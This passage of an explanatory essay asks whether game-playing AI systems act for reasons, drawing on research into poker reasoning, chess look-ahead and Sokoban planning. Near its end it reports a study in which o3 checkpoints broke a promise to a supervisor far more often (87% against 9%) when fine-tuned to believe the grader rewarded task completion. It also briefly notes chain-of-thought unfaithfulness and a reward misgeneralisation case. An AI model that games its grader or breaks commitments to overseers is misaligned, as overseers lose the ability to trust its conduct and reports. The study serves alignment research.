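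The step from reasoning to decision was much less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42% and calculated that it needed 16.7% to justify a call. It also wrote down the rule that it was supposed to raise if its chance exceeded that threshold by more than five percentage points, but then it called because the hand seemed marginal.

Mistakes like this made up a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. When Haiku broke its own rule, it chose the more cautious action 99.5% of the time, which suggests a general preference for caution rather than trouble comparing numbers. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut these mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Breaking the rule was not always bad poker, since the rule is a rough guide and not an equilibrium strategy, but in those hands Haiku's action did not follow from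 the numbers and rule it had written down.

The close match between stated decision and action does not prove that the decision caused the action either, since the same hidden process could produce both. Researchers can test for a cause by changing the question or the model's reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Wang describes two such studies from 2023. Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes into it to see how much the answer depended on the text.

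Another approach is to look inside the network. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives evidence that models playing repeated games form internal beliefs about the state of the game and use them to choose actions. A model's written explanation could leave out some of those beliefs.

Scores in the self-play results fell sharply when models stopped writing out their reasoning, which shows that writing it out matters to performance. The results do not show which parts of the text matter. One could test this directly in Haiku's hand by changing the 42% to 10% and letting the model continue. If it still called, the 42% was probably not the reason for the call.

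## Whether a learned player acts for reasons

If changing the 42% in Haiku's written reasoning also changed its action, the number would be a cause of the call. Test 6 concerns whether it would also be a reason, which depends on what counts as a reason. Four views on this have serious defenders.

### Four views of what a reason requires

On the behavioural view, a player is rational if its choices are consistent, whatever goes on inside it. Many economists have taken this approach since Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. Someone who picks tea when coffee costs the same reveals a preference for tea, and the person's choices are consistent as long as such preferences never form a circle.

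The philosopher Daniel Dennett extended the idea to minds in his 1971 essay *Intentional Systems*, which asked how someone could predict a chess computer's next move. If the program is good, working the move out from the circuits or the program is hopeless in practice. Assuming that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will pick the best move it can find is much easier. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and held that a system has beliefs and desires if the stance reliably predicts what it does. One of his examples is a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. Nothing in the code stated that belief, but an opponent who attributed it to the program could plan to chase the queen around the board.

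The process view holds that a player must also reach its good choices in the right way. Herbert Simon distinguished substantive rationality, which is choosing what suits one's goals in the circumstances, from procedural rationality, which is choosing as a result of appropriate deliberation. A machine that looks up the best move for every chess position in a stored table would pass test 1 (choosing the action of highest true value) perfectly without comparing any moves. Any weighing of reasons happened earlier, when someone compiled the table.

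On a third view, whether a player acts for reasons depends on how it learned and how it is built. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour counts as action when learning has linked it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets this condition, but so does an image classifier that learns to label pandas, which Butlin thinks is clearly not an agent. He therefore also requires that the system can produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. Reinforcement learning can teach a player to give up an immediate reward to reach a better position, while a classifier's labels do not affect which picture comes next.

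That makes reinforcement learners agents in a minimal sense. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can also act for reasons. This position is attractive because the predicted consequence that counts in favour of an action also helps cause the learner to choose it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for agency itself, the ability to model what would follow from different actions.

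Sceptics hold that words like "belief" and "intention" do not belong in descriptions of these programs at all. Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* reports that DeepNash's designers are cautious about the word "bluff", which comes close to this view. The best argument for the view is that the training already explains the behaviour. A learner in Kuhn poker starts to bluff because bluffing loses less than passing, and adding an intention to mislead explains nothing further. A sceptic can still call the player an agent, since some philosophers explain agency without treating mental states as causes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

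### One network, two players

Leela Chess Zero lets us compare these views with almost everything else held constant, because two players can be built from the same network. One makes the move to which the network gives the highest probability, and the other uses the network to guide a tree search. The network is strong even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

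On the behavioural view, the network alone and the network with search are both rational players, one somewhat better than the other. A sceptic would say that search only adds more arithmetic. On the process view, the network with search counts as rational because it compares continuations before it moves, but whether the network alone counts as rational depends on what happens inside it.

On Butlin's account, the searching player acts for reasons, while the network alone has at most minimal agency. Even minimal agency is uncertain, because Jenner and colleagues explain that the network learned by imitating the results of an earlier version's searches. Butlin says that this kind of training, supervised learning, does not produce agents, but here the searches had selected the imitated moves because of where they led. In Stratego, his account would imply that Ataraxos can bluff for a reason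 when it searches, while DeepNash bluffs without a reason because it never searches.

These verdicts assume that a network playing without search does not look ahead. Researchers have tested that assumption by examining what networks compute.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero, taking the concepts from the hand-written evaluation terms of the chess program Stockfish. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose a move.

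Jenner and colleagues therefore also changed values inside the network. Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square, so they could replace the values for one square with those from a slightly altered position. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the values for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing lands on h4 until White's next turn.

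In a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, doing this to the square of the player's follow-up move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to cutting it from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a component that carries information from the follow-up square back to the square of the first move. They set a single number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

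This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But the 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, were ones that this network solved and a weaker one did not. The effects were also smaller when the opponent did not immediately recapture on the same square. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.

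Leela's network learned from search results, so its look-ahead could be a compressed copy of that search. Studying Leela therefore can't show whether learning from reward alone would produce similar look-ahead.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a single-player puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. To count as planning, the agent had to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let this influence how it acted.

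Using probes, the researchers could read from the network which way the agent would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes changed when the first one was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate. The ability to benefit from extra time appeared at about the same stage of training as the internal routes.

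The researchers then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to represent the agent taking the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% for random alterations of similar size. Similar alterations to the route of a box succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

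Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network stores its planned moves in 59 of its internal channels, which are sets of values laid out like the board. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using weights that encode how each move changes a position. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few steps, so that an alternative can replace them.

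A player built without a model can therefore learn part of one and use it to plan. Butlin's distinction may still hold, but checking whether the designers included a search procedure is not enough to apply it. The question is then whether a partial, learned model is enough for a player to act for reasons.

Sokoban has no opponent and no hidden information, so none of this shows that a network like DeepNash's considers what its opponent believes. The Sokoban network also has a layout that matches the board and runs several rounds of computation before each move, which probably makes planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

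Written plans are weaker evidence than these experiments. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that wrote a conditional plan in tic-tac-toe and played the best move, even though it misdescribed the board in the same response.

### Right answers that do not become moves

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

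The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found still worked in these positions. However, the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the winning moves required a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's activity to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

The search that normally supplies the training targets put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training objective was not at fault. A preference for safety presumably works well in most games, but the network also applied it in positions where it was a mistake.

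These cases are awkward for the process view, because something like deliberation takes place but does not determine the choice. Philosophers call it akrasia when a person acts against their own better judgement. Leela's network gives some support for the comparison. In 97% of the puzzles, its estimate of who would win was better for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. But it produces those estimates only when someone feeds it both resulting positions, which does not happen when the network plays alone. It is more like a person who has not compared the two outcomes but would see the mistake if asked to.

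### From "trained on reward" to "wants reward"

Even if a player acts for reasons, its ultimate reason may not be to get reward, because the goal a designer wrote down might not be the one the agent learned. The reward hypothesis is a separate claim that maximising a reward signal can express every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the dogmas of the field. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would concern how to describe goals, not which goals an agent learns.

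Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the assumption. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that in policy-gradient methods such as PPO, reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later learns how the button works, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed, so it has no particular motive to seize it.

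Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that it need not produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not make that their overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

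One respondent on the Alignment Forum, where Turner's essay appeared, agreed that trained policies are probably not purely optimising anything, but stressed that gradient descent still searches for policies that earn a lot of reward. Both points can be true, because the search influences what a policy does and Turner's claim is about why the policy does it.

His argument fits the players of board and video games well. A typical policy network receives the game state, not the reward, as input, and it plays the same way after training ends and the rewards stop. The hiders that ran away forever exploited a flaw in the game, but training would have reinforced that trick whether or not anything in the network represented reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values attached to plans in the Sokoban agent did not reflect path length, even though the reward included a penalty of 0.1 for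 every step.

Players like AlphaZero are harder to classify because their search explicitly favours moves with a high predicted result. But in training, winning and being rewarded for winning are the same event, so we cannot tell from a player's moves which of the two it pursues. The hypothesis that it wants to win predicts its moves as well as the hypothesis that it wants reward, and doesn't require the player to represent its own training.

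Language models are an exception, which Turner said he had not analysed. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have been trained on text about rewards, graders and training. Højmark and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes them act on that knowledge. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents stated that the automated grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set stated the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

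| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards. The trend was also upward in coding tests where the documents described a grader whose style preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, but it was stronger in some tests than in others.

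The results do not establish that the model wants reward for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model might satisfy its grader to protect some other goal. But the results do show that models trained on reward seek it in some cases, even though such training does not guarantee this. Reward-seeking is more plausible when the learner can represent the process that rewards it, which a network that sees only a chessboard cannot do.

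### Blind spots in programs and people

KataGo's failure to save a surrounded group may not show that it never understood Go, since people also have persistent blind spots. In experiments that Merim Bilalić and colleagues published in 2008, strong chess players who noticed a familiar checkmate often missed a shorter one in the same position. Few people would conclude from this that the players had no reasons for their moves.

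Any player's mistake counts against test 1, and an exploitable mistake also counts against test 3 (being unexploitable). A single blind spot is only weak evidence that a player fails test 6 (acting for reasons), because people who act for reasons sometimes act for bad ones or overlook good ones. How the player responds to correction is more informative.

People are better than KataGo at learning from their losses, but the difference is one of degree. A person who loses a large group twice in the same way will start watching for the trick, while a frozen copy of KataGo will lose to it indefinitely. However, the frozen copy can't learn because its designers have switched off its learning. Further training stopped the original adversary but not new versions of its attack, which suggests that KataGo had learned particular defences without learning to recognise in general when a group is in danger.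 People can also fix one error without understanding its cause.

Another test is to give the player more time to search. With enough search, Leela finds the winning moves that its network discards, so those errors resemble the mistakes a person makes in haste. KataGo kept losing most games to its adversary however long it searched, so its error also lies in the judgements that guide the search.

### What each view predicts

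If the behavioural view is right, someone who knows only a player's goal and past choices can forecast its moves about as well as someone who can also examine its network. The checkmates Leela passed up are a problem for the simplest forecast, that it will play the best move it can find. A defender of the view could add that the network prefers safe moves, just as Dennett's programmer added that a rival program liked to bring its queen out early. The view would be hard to defend if forecasters with access to the network kept doing better after such additions.

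According to the process view, a player that deliberates should differ from one that looks up its answers, even if they make the same moves under normal conditions. Extra time should help only the player that deliberates, and disrupting its deliberation should change its choice. The Sokoban agent behaves like a deliberator in both respects, although it has no separate search procedure.

The most useful test of Butlin's account is to change what counts as success. Psychologists do this by training a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unpleasant, and seeing whether the rat still presses the lever. In chess, researchers could change the rules after training so that stalemating the opponent, normally a draw, counts as a win. A player with a search procedure, once given the new rule, would aim for any stalemates its search reached, but its network's estimates of more distant positions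 would still reflect the old rule. A network without a search procedure would play as before until someone retrained it. If a network that looks ahead internally also adapted without retraining, then the line should not be drawn between players with and without a search procedure.

If the sceptical view is right, descriptions of mechanism should succeed where talk of beliefs and desires fails. The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, so an observer might say it wants to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it takes whichever route its network first connects from a box to a target, and they used this finding to make it choose the longer one. The mechanistic explanation gave the better prediction in this case, but the mechanism it described was still one for making plans.
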